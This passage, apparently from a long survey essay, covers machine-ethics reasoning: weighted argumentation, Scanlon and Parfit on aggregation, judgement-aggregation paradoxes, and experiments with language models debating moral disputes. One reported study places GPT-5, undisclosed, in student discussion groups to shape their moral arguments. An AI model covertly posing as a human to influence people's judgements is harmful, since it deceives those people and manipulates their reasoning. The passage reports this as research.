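1. Filter the reasons. The partner's privacy reason has a weight of 1, so it drops out. The other three remain.
2. Build arguments, with one moral reason in each. Undisputed facts determine whose objection it is to make. The smoker can object on grounds of privacy because the information is about the smoker, who has not consented to sharing it. The partner can argue for disclosure on grounds of autonomy, because people who know more can make better choices. The smoker's autonomy reason produces no argument, because only the person receiving the information can use the rule about autonomy.
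3. Compare the arguments. Each has the weight of its moral reason, and an attack fails if the attacker is weaker. Privacy at 3 defeats autonomy at 2, so the device keeps the secret.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use ASPIC+ to build the arguments and accept those in the grounded extension. Applying their rules to small variations shows how much depends on the numbers:

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
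| None | Keep the secret |
| The smoker has consented to disclosure | Tell the partner |
| The smoker's privacy weight is 2 | No verdict |
| The smoker's privacy weight is 1 | Tell the partner |
| The partner's autonomy weight is 4 | Tell the partner |

The procedure favours privacy here because the smoker's reason is stronger than the partner's, not because it ranks privacy above autonomy in general. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also considered an older method, which builds a separate graph for each person and accepts only what everyone's graph supports, but they found it too cautious. If a self-driving car has to either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paintwork, the older method might support neither action, even though the pedestrian has a very strong reason and the owner a weak one.

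A single weight also makes the verdict ambiguous, because "Tell the partner" could mean that the device must tell or only that it may. Tucker's distinction between requiring and justifying weight, which *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* formalises, would separate these two meanings.

### Should objections add up?

Suppose the smoker lives with nine other people, and each of them has an autonomy reason of weight 2 for wanting to know. The device still keeps the secret, because each of the nine arguments loses to the privacy argument separately and the procedure never adds them together. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do not work through such a case, but they say that the number of reasons is irrelevant because contractualism doesn't allow people to aggregate them.

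Scanlon's example supports this rule. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting the broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. If pleasures add up, then with enough viewers it would be right to leave Jones in pain. But no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Rawls similarly criticized utilitarianism for ignoring the separateness of persons. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined pleasure, so it could not justify Jones's pain to anyone.

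The example supports the 2026 framework less than it supports Scanlon, because the framework's threshold could exclude the viewers' objections. If missing part of a match has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2, the framework drops those objections before comparing any. The ban on adding objections together then matters only for those serious enough to pass the threshold, where it is hardest to defend.

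In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that Scanlon should drop the ban. He imagines doctors who can treat either Jack or a larger group of people, all aged 25. The table gives the age each would live to.

| | No treatment | Treatment that favours Jack | The other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack 30, others 70 | Jack 70, others 70 | Jack 30, others 75 |
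| Case Two | Everyone 30 | Jack 70, others 30 | Everyone 35 |

If only the strongest individual claim counts, the doctors should give Jack his 40 years in both cases, however many others there are. In Case One that is fairly plausible, at least if there are no more than about twenty others. In Case Two it would mean giving Jack 40 years rather than giving five years each to him and a million others, a conclusion Parfit calls "clearly false". He thinks it would be better to give everyone five years even if there were only six or seven others.

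Parfit concludes that Scanlon has misdiagnosed what is wrong with utilitarianism. Utilitarians are right that numbers count, but wrong to think it makes no difference how benefits are distributed. Jack has the better claim in Case One because he would otherwise die at 30 while the others live to 70. Parfit would therefore give stronger claims to people who are worse off. A designer could build that into the weights of the 2026 framework, but it would not help with Case Two, where everybody is equally badly off without treatment and the others need to be able to appeal to their numbers.

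Scanlon himself concedes that the number of people affected can break a tie between equal burdens, and that it can count when one burden is not much smaller than another. The framework includes neither concession. If one person has an objection of weight 3 and two people have opposing objections of weight 3, the arguments defeat one another and there is no verdict. The second concession would be harder to add, because the weights only rank reasons. They don't show whether a 2 is nearly as strong as a 3 or far weaker. Adding weights together would require a scale that measures how far apart they are.

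The ban on combining reasons also goes further than Scanlon's theory requires. Scanlon objects to combining different people's complaints, but the framework does not combine one person's reasons either. If the partner has an autonomy reason of 2 and a health reason of 2, the smoker's reason of 3 outweighs each of them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues leave for future work arguments that involve several moral reasons.

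The case of the nine housemates is closer to Parfit's second case than to the football match, since each housemate has a reason that the framework treats as serious. Keeping the secret may still be right, because the cigarette is the smoker's own business. But comparing 3 with 2 doesn't capture this justification, which is that privacy gives the smoker a claim to decide and the housemates' interest does not override it.

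### Where the weights come from

Comparing the smoker's 3 with the partner's 2 assumes that both numbers are on the same scale, just as the tax example assumed for utilities. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from the context. They acknowledge that people who set their own weights could manipulate which arguments win. In the example, the partner could do this by reporting a 4 instead of a 2. Not adding reasons up makes manipulation a worse problem in one respect, because a single exaggerated objection can defeat any number of honest ones.

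Personal weights are also hard to reconcile with the requirement that reasons be generic. The framework ensures that people appeal to values anyone could share, but not that anyone in their position could claim the same strength for the appeal. An unusually secretive smoker gets a 3 for privacy where another smoker would get a 1. Under Scanlon's test, the strength of the appeal would depend on how much privacy matters to people who have something personal to keep from a partner.

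Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that the link between their ordering of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal. One gap is that Scanlon tests principles for general use, while their framework compares doing one act with not doing it. A principle that lets household devices pass on secrets would affect everyone who lives with such a device, and they might object more strongly than the smoker does.

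The framework also reaches its verdict in one step, so the smoker cannot hear the partner's reason and withdraw the objection, as Scanlon's reasonable person would. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues want to extend the framework to dialogues in which people challenge and revise their positions, and to sequences of decisions, since the effect of a disclosure may depend on what the device has already revealed. For now, the device can consider only the values that someone has listed for it. The cigarette case is a worked example and provides no evidence about how people would judge the verdicts.

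### Weighing the facts of the case

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) attaches weights to facts but not to moral principles. In the paper's example, a care robot brings a patient medicine that would probably help her, and she refuses it. The principle of acting for her benefit supports giving her the medicine, while the principle of respecting her autonomy supports not giving it. The risk to her health has a weight of 7, and her refusal has a weight of 9 because she is very reluctant.

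Their system first sets out the two consistent positions, each of which follows one principle and violates the other. The user can then set an "inconsistency budget", the weight of attacks she is willing to ignore. A budget of 7 allows a third position that follows both principles. It supports both actions, with a weight of 7 for giving the medicine and 9 for not giving it. Baldi and colleagues read this as a slight recommendation to respect the refusal, and a human operator can override that recommendation. They want the system to lay out an ethical conflict and leave the decision to a person.

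This system does not add up reasons either, at least with the settings in the example. An argument is only as strong as its weakest fact, and when several attacks are ignored, only the heaviest counts. Keeping both principles means ignoring two attacks of weight 7, which together count as 7 rather than 14.

Leaving the principles unweighted avoids ranking autonomy and benefit in general, but the advice still depends on comparing a 7 for medical risk with a 9 for reluctance, and it isn't obvious what makes these comparable. If the patient had refused more mildly, with a weight of 6, the same comparison would favour giving her the medicine. Many people would say that a quiet refusal deserves as much respect as a vehement one. The patient's reduced mental capacity also counts towards the risk to her health but does not affect the weight of her refusal, although a doctor would probably first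 consider how it bears on the refusal.

In *Modelling Moral Debate using Reason-based Abstract Argumentation Theory*, Jackson, Luck and Black define a game for moral debates that gives people's moral judgements a more direct role. They see the lack of universal criteria for assessing moral reasoning as the main obstacle to a formal model. Their model combines the philosopher John Broome's concept of a reason with an extended form of abstract argumentation. They demonstrate it with a debate about trolley problems, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If people judge the reasons as they come up, nobody has to decide beforehand how many points a life or a secret is worth. But people may judge the same reason differently, and the debate then needs a way to combine their judgements.

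## Voting on arguments and its paradoxes

People can hear the same arguments, agree about which ones attack which, and still accept different ones. Combining their views on several connected claims is the problem of judgement aggregation. Taking a majority vote on each claim, the obvious method, can produce results that are inconsistent with each other.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a police officer, the teenager's mother and a social worker form a panel to decide whether the smart home should call the police. They agree that it should if and only if the smoking was recreational and recreational smoking by a minor is serious enough for the police. They vote as follows:

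| | Recreational? | Serious enough? | Call the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mother | Yes | No | No |
| Social worker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so the panel is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. If the panel votes on the conditions and derives the conclusion, the house calls the police, but if the panel votes only on the conclusion, the house does not.

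In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two propositions, p and q, together with "p and q" and the negations of all three. No method of combining their judgements meets all these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method gives a result for every combination of judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
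- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. What the group accepts is consistent and includes every proposition under consideration that follows from it.

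The panel's votes are enough to prove the theorem for three people. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, the method has to treat these three propositions alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction. (Similar votes exist for every larger odd number of people. An even number can split equally over p, so that the method must accept both p and its negation or neither.)

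A group can avoid the paradox by giving up one of the conditions. Voting only on p and q gives up systematicity, because the group then treats the conclusion differently from p and q. Requiring unanimity gives up completeness, because often neither a proposition nor its negation has everyone's support.

### A vote on four arguments

Since people can leave an argument undecided, one might hope that arguments avoid the dilemma. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, extend earlier work by Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé that shows otherwise. All their voters see the same Dung graph, and each voter accepts, rejects or leaves undecided every argument in it. A voter's position is well-formed if it follows two rules:

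- Accept an argument if and only if you reject all its attackers.
- Reject an argument if and only if you accept at least one of its attackers.

Suppose the panel considers four arguments:

- A: Alert the police.
- B: Alert the parents.
- C: No one need be alerted.
- D: Someone must be alerted.

A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D. Only three positions are well-formed, and each member of the panel holds a different one:

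| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Mother | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Social worker | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Majority | None | None | Reject | Accept |

The panel rejects C without accepting either of the arguments that attack it. The house learns that it must alert someone, but not whom.

The same thing can happen when nobody is undecided. Suppose the social worker wants to alert the family doctor, and the three options attack C and one another. Everybody now rejects C and accepts D, so the panel agrees unanimously that someone must be alerted, but it rejects each of the three options by two votes to one.

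Voting argument by argument treats all voters alike and all arguments alike, and it respects unanimity. Awad and colleagues prove that the group never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. Suppose Y attacks X, and more people accept X than reject it. Everyone who accepts X rejects Y, and everyone who accepts Y rejects X, so more people reject Y than accept it. Its flaw is that the group can reject an argument without accepting any argument that attacks it.

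A more sophisticated rule would not solve the problem either. If only the officer and the mother vote, both reject C, while A and B each get one vote for and one against. A rule that treats voters alike and arguments alike must then give A and B the same label. But every well-formed position that rejects C accepts one of A and B and rejects the other. So no such rule can both respect unanimity and always produce a well-formed result. Awad and colleagues prove this for every even number of voters. They prove a similar result for multiples of three, even without ties, if the group may not give an argument a label that nobody chose.

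They also identify graphs on which argument-by-argument voting is safe, provided no vote ends in a tie. One sufficient condition is that each argument has at most one attacker that a voter could leave undecided. C fails this condition because a voter could leave both of its attackers, A and B, undecided. A choice among several actions, with doing nothing as the alternative, easily produces a graph that fails the condition.

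### What the remedies give up

The panel could vote on some of the arguments and derive the rest. If it votes on A and B, neither gets a majority, so all four arguments are undecided and the result doesn't reflect the majority for alerting someone. If it votes first on D and then holds a runoff between A and B, the social worker has the deciding vote and the house alerts somebody. But the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the chair began with separate yes-or-no votes on "alert the police" and "alert the parents", each would get one vote in favour and fail, and the house would alert nobody.

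In 2011 Martin Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi proposed three methods under which the group never accepts an argument that a member rejects, and never rejects one that a member accepts. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2016) describes how they work. The sceptical method starts by accepting or rejecting only those arguments on which everyone agrees. The credulous and super credulous methods also accept or reject an argument when some members do so and all the others are undecided. Later steps restore consistency.

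All three methods leave the panel undecided on everything. The credulous method at first rejects C, because two members reject it and nobody accepts it. But C then has no accepted attacker, so it goes back to undecided. No member has to defend a result that contradicts her own view, but the house has no instructions. In the version with the family doctor, these methods discard the unanimous judgement that someone must be alerted.

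Another approach is to compare whole positions and choose the well-formed one that differs least from the votes. If each differing label counts as one, the officer's position and the mother's each have a total difference of 6 from the panel's votes, while the social worker's has 8. The house should then alert either the police or the parents, with a tiebreaker to decide which. But if "undecided" counts as halfway between accepting and rejecting, all three positions have a total difference of 4. A designer who treats the distance measure as a technical detail may therefore decide, without noticing, whether the house can still make no recommendation.

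### Disagreement about the attacks

People may also disagree about which arguments attack which. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss (2017) study rules that combine several people's graphs into one. They ask which features shared by every individual graph are preserved in the combined one.

Majority voting can make a group reject an argument that every member accepts. Suppose all three panelists think the house should alert the parents, and all agree that the teenager's privacy counts against it. The officer thinks the boy's age answers this objection, the mother thinks the danger to his health does, and the social worker thinks his earlier consent does. The objection gets three votes and enters the group's graph, but each reply gets only one vote and is left out. The group therefore rejects the argument for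 alerting the parents, because its graph contains no reply to the objection.

Chen and Endriss consider rules that decide each attack separately and treat all attacks alike. With enough arguments in the graph, they find the following:

| Feature of every individual graph | Rules that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Certain arguments do not conflict | Any rule that includes only attacks somebody supports |
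| A certain set is admissible | Only the nomination rule, if the rule also treats voters alike |
| The grounded extension is not empty | Only rules that give someone a veto |
| There are no cycles of attacks | Only rules that give someone a veto |
| A certain argument is acceptable | Only dictatorship |
| A certain set is the grounded extension | Only dictatorship |

(The results about admissibility and dictatorship assume in addition that the group includes every attack that all voters support and none that nobody supports. The result about admissibility also assumes that extra support for an attack never causes the group to drop it.)

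The nomination rule includes every attack that at least one person supports, so no objection is ignored. In the privacy example, it would keep all three replies. But it also allows one participant to create a deadlock by attacking whatever the others accept. A participant with a veto can instead keep any attack out of the group's graph, which in a moral dialogue lets her decide which objections count. If her own graph contains an argument with no attackers, that argument has no attackers in the group's graph either, so the grounded extension cannot be empty.

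### Which outcomes people prefer

Awad and colleagues tested whether people prefer to follow the majority or to remain undecided. In 2015 they recruited 400 US residents online. Each participant read six stories in which a committee of ten had voted on arguments for and against a conclusion. In one story, a virologist advises the government to stock up on flu medicine, and the committee members disagree about whether he has a financial interest in the companies that make it. Participants judged whether the committee should accept the conclusion or declare itself undecided and leave the matter for further investigation.

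Overall, 64% of the answers followed the majority. This preference was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions, and participants never significantly preferred indecision. They were less willing to follow a majority of six to four than one of nine to one. They were also less willing to follow the majority when the decision would harm a particular person, such as a footballer facing a ban (59%, compared with 68% otherwise).

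Caminada and Pigozzi's methods are meant for groups whose members must all defend the result. But telling participants that every committee member would have to defend the decision, or share the blame for a mistake, made no significant difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the minority's discomfort at defending a decision they opposed against everyone's discomfort at defending indecision, which nobody voted for. With a six-to-four vote, following the majority causes less total discomfort if defending indecision is more than 40% as unpleasant as defending a decision one opposed.

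These results show that people accept majority decisions on connected arguments in easy cases. In the stories, all the majorities supported the same conclusion, so participants never faced the paradox. Indecision was also fairly harmless because someone would look into the matter later, but the house may have to act tonight.

### Lying about arguments and hiding them

So far the panelists have voted honestly. Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation*, examine when a voter can gain by lying under Caminada and Pigozzi's methods. They assume each voter wants the group's result to be as close as possible to her own position.

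Suppose only the officer and the social worker vote, and they use the credulous method. The officer accepts A and the social worker is undecided, so the house calls the police. If the social worker pretends to accept B, the votes on A and B conflict and everything becomes undecided. She gets the result she wanted, and the officer is worse off.

Lies under the sceptical method are kinder. If only the officer and the mother vote, honesty leaves everything undecided. The mother's position differs from this result on all four arguments but from the officer's position on only two, so she may prefer calling the police to having no result. She then pretends to agree with the officer, and both are better off. Awad and colleagues find that strategic lies under the sceptical method never hurt the other voters. (If the officer and the mother both give way at once, they merely swap positions and remain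 deadlocked.)

A party can also gain by withholding an argument. Once the teenager claims that the smoking was medical, the argument for calling the police depends on the observation that it was recreational. If only the manufacturer has this observation, and it prefers not to report its customers, it gains by saying nothing.

Mechanism design is the study of rules that make honesty each party's best strategy. Rahwan and Kate Larson applied it to argumentation in 2008. In their setting, the parties choose which arguments to reveal, and a judge computes the grounded extension. A party who wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible then has no reason to hide any, provided that none of them attacks another, directly or indirectly. (An indirect attack might defeat the argument that defends the other one.)

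This result doesn't cover the manufacturer, because it wants the teenager's argument to win and its own observation would defeat that argument. If the manufacturer hides the observation from the judge, a better way of evaluating arguments cannot help. To prevent this, someone would have to require the manufacturer to disclose the sensor logs and check that it does. Someone would also have to check for made-up evidence, because the judge cannot recognise it from the graph.

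### Does voting avoid moral commitments?

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, who is also one of the Jiminy's designers, argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that voting only moves the moral decision elsewhere. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, even though part of voting's appeal to AI designers is that it seems to spare them from deciding what is right. They cite Seth Baum, who made a similar argument in 2020.

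Baum and Slavkovik contrast their view with a 2024 paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, should guide how AI developers deal with diverse human feedback. The two positions seem more compatible than this contrast suggests, because a developer can choose a voting method by its formal properties, as Conitzer and colleagues recommend, and still admit that preferring one property to another is partly a moral choice.

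Baum and Slavkovik illustrate the importance of the method with a system that has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. They mark three considerations as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (0) for each option:

| Consideration | Remove the post | Leave it online |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | 0 | + |
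| It is a historical document | − | + |

If an option needs two favourable marks to be permissible, leaving the post online is the only permissible option. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible, even though the considerations and marks are the same. The result of a vote can also depend on the method, as when the panel's choice between voting on the conditions and voting on the conclusion determined whether the house called the police.

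Anonymity can also be challenged, even though it seems fair. Baum and Slavkovik note that a person's background and experience may give her view special weight. They also discuss Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism, under which some matters are for the individual to decide, not the group. A method that counts everyone's vote equally on every question does not allow for this. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want her phone to block such pictures, whatever other users think. The teenager could likewise claim that a panel should not vote on his medical information.

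Voting can still be useful, because people who will never agree on how much privacy is worth may agree to be bound by a vote. Baum and Slavkovik do not reject collective procedures, but they object to hidden ones, such as training a model on many people's feedback without stating how it combines their judgements. They want the assumptions to be explicit and open to revision.

### Does exchanging reasons first help?

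Exchanging reasons can make the paradox rarer but does not remove it. In the 2014 paper by Awad and colleagues, the paradox arises even though the voters have seen every argument before they vote.

Discussion helps if it brings enough people to the same position. If the mother persuades the social worker, two of the three panelists agree on all four arguments, and majority voting returns their position.

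List proved in 2003 that majority voting is consistent, even when voters disagree, if they can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The panel in the discursive dilemma cannot do this. The social worker is alone in denying that the smoking was recreational, the mother is alone in thinking it not serious enough, and the officer is alone in wanting to call the police. Each of the three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two. Some evidence suggests that discussion moves people towards this structure. List, Robert Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that citizens who discussed an issue in a deliberative poll came closer to ranking the options along a single dimension. However, they studied rankings of policies, not judgements about connected arguments.

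Discussion can also create the paradox. Suppose that at first only the officer has a view. The other two are undecided on all four arguments, so the majority is too, which is consistent. After discussion, the mother concludes that the house should alert the parents, while the social worker remains undecided. The panel now rejects doing nothing but cannot agree on whom to alert.

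## Experiments with language models as debaters and mediators

People discuss moral questions in ordinary language, but a formal system cannot use their reasons until someone has written them as rules or arguments. A language model can process a complaint in prose without that step, generate an objection that no designer listed, and respond to the answer.

In exchange, the parties lose the guarantees of formal argumentation. Dung's definitions determine which arguments in a graph are accepted, so anyone who repeats the computation gets the same result. A language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question or reorders the speakers, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

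### Models judging everyday quarrels

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026) had language models debate 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the disputes that had most divided the forum's commenters from a set of 3,272 posts. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

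The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A debate ended as soon as they agreed, or after four rounds. Their instructions were to make finding the "correct verdict" the top priority and not to switch merely to reach consensus.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared two protocols. In one, the models answer simultaneously and see each other's verdicts and explanations only before the next round. In the other, they take turns, so the second model has already read the first one's answer. With simultaneous answers, pairs of models produced these results:

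| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The three outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

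The percentages in the last column are shares of all 1,000 disputes, including those where the models agreed at once and had nothing to revise. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first in 464 disputes. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT-4.1 in six.

The changes were mostly toward GPT-4.1's position. It cleared the poster and blamed the other party in about 80% of its first answers, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. After debating GPT-4.1, Claude most often moved from blaming both parties to clearing the poster, and Gemini from blaming the poster to clearing them. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, Gemini's most common change was from blaming the poster to blaming both. The final verdicts therefore depended heavily on which model changed its answers least. This is worrying because the models read only the poster's side of the story, and GPT-4.1, which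 changed its answers least, also sided with the poster most often.

Turn-taking made GPT-4.1 much more compliant. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. With the order reversed, only 40% did, fewer than when the two answered independently. Reading GPT-4.1's answer first seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it. When all three models took turns, nearly every debate reached consensus, but the verdict still depended on the order. They cleared the poster in over 70% of disputes when GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second.

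To separate stubbornness from conformity, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which each possible verdict v gets a score:

score(v) = b + d + α·(1 if v was the model's own last verdict) + β·(times v came up in earlier rounds) + γ·(times v has come up in this round)

b is the model's general tendency to give v, and d is how well v suits the dispute. The probability that the model gives v is proportional to e raised to v's score. If the model gave v in the previous round, that multiplies the odds of v by e^α, and each model that has already given v in the current round multiplies them by e^γ.

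| Model | Own previous verdict (e^α) | Each matching verdict this round (e^γ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

Depending on the protocol, GPT-4.1 is therefore either the least likely of the three models to change its verdict or the most likely to conform to the others. Whoever chooses the speaking order of such models has a good deal of control over the verdict, even without changing any argument.

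When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that consensus mattered as much as correctness, all three revised more often, though GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. The paper states that consensus did not become more common, but in its table, failures to agree fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT-4.1. Telling the models to prioritise convincing their opponent raised the failure rate for every pair, to between 15% and 24%.

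The prospect of a debate may also have changed Gemini's verdicts. It cleared the poster in about 27% of disputes when asked for a verdict alone, and in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had seen any other answer. The difference can't be a response to another debater's arguments, but its cause is uncertain because the two prompts differed in several ways.

To compare the models' reasons, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, and the other two more to empathy and constructive dialogue. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. Persuasion could explain this difference, but so could a model first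 adopting its opponent's verdict and then writing an explanation to fit.

These debates differ from Black and Bentley's simulations, in which each agent held arguments that the other lacked, so talking gave both more arguments to consider. The language models all read the same post and could only draw attention to different parts of it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and they note that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

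### Better judgement or different judgement

The Reddit disputes have no known correct verdicts, so the experiment shows that debate changes verdicts but not whether it improves them. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure improvement.

Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, used such questions to test a theory that people argue lazily for their own side but examine other people's arguments critically, so groups reason better than their members. His main experiment gave 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to four models, ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters. Over four rounds, each model answered, criticised every other model's answer and revised its own. He ran the experiment three times.

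The mixed group's scores improved and moved closer together. Pecher then removed parts of the procedure to find out what had caused this:

| Change to the debate | Result |
|---|---|
| Critics send irrelevant text | Larger models barely change, smaller ones fluctuate and get worse |
| Each model revises alone | Scores stay almost constant |
| Models may not revise | Scores stay constant, except for one model that improves anyway |
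| All four models are identical | No improvement, and some decline among small and medium models |

The gains therefore seem to come from real criticism by models that differ from one another. Pecher also checked ten questions by hand. From his figures, a model was correct about 90% of the time after valid criticism and 53% after invalid criticism. The criticism may not have caused this difference, because an easy question makes both valid criticism and a correct answer more likely.

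Debate could also do harm. Models that agreed on a wrong answer often led a model that had been right to adopt it, and groups of only small models tended to get worse. On questions that required remembering an exact quotation, the models did not engage with one another's answers, since there was nothing to reason about.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, are more sceptical about debate on questions with known answers. They cite a 2025 result by Choi, Zhu and Li that in standard debates a model's belief follows a martingale, meaning that its expected value after an exchange equals its current value. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% before an exchange, the probability afterwards averages 60%, though it may rise or fall in a particular debate. On this account, most of the measured gains come from majority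 voting among the models. The martingale result concerns debates in which nothing pushes revisions towards the truth, so Pecher's result is compatible with it if instructing diverse models to look for errors provides such a push.

Giovannelli and Kent think debate is more useful on questions where a better argument could defeat any position, which would include most moral questions. In their system, CHAL, each debater keeps a structured record of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each item. A separate model, the adjudicator, scores every challenge and reply for logic and for ethics under a chosen ethical system. The user sets how much the logic and ethics scores count.

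A small example with invented numbers shows what these weights do. Suppose a challenge scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ethics has weight w and logic has weight 1 − w, the challenge leads by

(0.8 − 0.4w) − (0.5 + 0.4w) = 0.3 − 0.8w.

If a side needs a lead of 0.1 to win, the same arguments lead to different outcomes depending on w. The challenge succeeds when w is at most 0.25, the reply succeeds when w is at least 0.5, and the matter is unresolved in between.

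The experiment found the same kind of reversal. Two debaters, an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural, argued about whether free will exists, in ten runs of five rounds for each setting. The empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator scored logic, either alone or together with duty-based ethics. The believer in the supernatural came out ahead with similar arguments when the adjudicator scored only duty-based ethics. An ethical theory is an odd standard for judging whether free will exists, but the result matters for moral dialogue because the outcome of a debate can depend on the adjudicator's values, much as the choice between the three taxpayers' proposals depended on the choice function.

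Adding a third debater with a different outlook made the final positions of all three vary less from run to run. Giovannelli and Kent describe this as refinement, but a more stable outcome isn't necessarily better justified. The same model (o4-mini) played every debater and the adjudicator.

CHAL's scoring also favors positions with more claims, which suits moral argument poorly. By default, it computes the strength of a debater's position as the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1). A single claim with strength 0.9 gives 0.45, while four claims with strength 0.6 give 0.48. With these strengths, someone whose whole case is that they never consented would lose to an opponent with four weaker reasons.

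The evidence supports using debate between models for the factual parts of a moral dispute, if the models differ and somebody can check the answers. In the smart home, models could usefully criticise one another's reading of the sensor data. The evidence does not support using debate to decide whether the parents' claim to privacy outweighs the law, because an observer cannot tell whether a model that changes its verdict on that question has corrected a mistake.

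### A model as one of the group

Models can also take part in discussions among people. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, placed GPT-5 in small groups of university students without telling the students. The groups discussed whether to program a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, to protect the passenger, or to choose at random. Each student decided alone, discussed the case by text for ten minutes, and decided again.

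The 217 students formed 93 groups. In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the others, two students had a GPT-5 teammate prompted to be either supportive and eager for consensus (29 groups) or contrarian and sceptical (33 groups). Only about a quarter of the students in those groups detected the machine.

| | Humans only | Supportive model | Contrarian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with a reason or a qualification | 76% | 86% | 77% |
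| Average drift between moral themes | 6.48 | 4.16 | 4.72 |
| Estimated probability of changing one's decision | 17% | 21% | 30% |

The supportive model had a statistically significant effect on the quality of claims, though the evidence was not very strong (p = 0.028). Both kinds of model reduced drift, a measure of how far the moral themes in the second half of a discussion differed from those in the first. Less drift may mean that the group was more focused or, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, that it stopped looking for other considerations too early.

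Overall, 20.5% of the students changed their decision. The differences between the three kinds of group were not significant, and the estimates are very imprecise. For the contrarian groups, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 51%. The best predictor of a change was the student's first choice. Students who first chose randomisation were the most likely to change, and those who first chose to save the pedestrians were the least likely. Jin and colleagues conclude that the machine affected how students argued more than what they decided. The data fit that conclusion, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a sizeable effect on decisions.

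They also report that the contrarian model modestly broadened the moral considerations students raised. The evidence for this is thin, because a larger share of the moral language in those groups was about care, which was already by far the most common theme in every group.

Another limitation of the design is that groups with a model had two people rather than three, so some of the differences may come from having one fewer person to change the subject. A comparison with pairs of students without a model would help to separate the effect of the model from that of group size. The students were also strangers with nothing at stake, unlike a family deciding what its smart home should report to the police.

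### The Habermas Machine

A mediator, unlike a debater or a teammate, is supposed to express what the group thinks without adding a position of its own. The best-known attempt to build one is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas.

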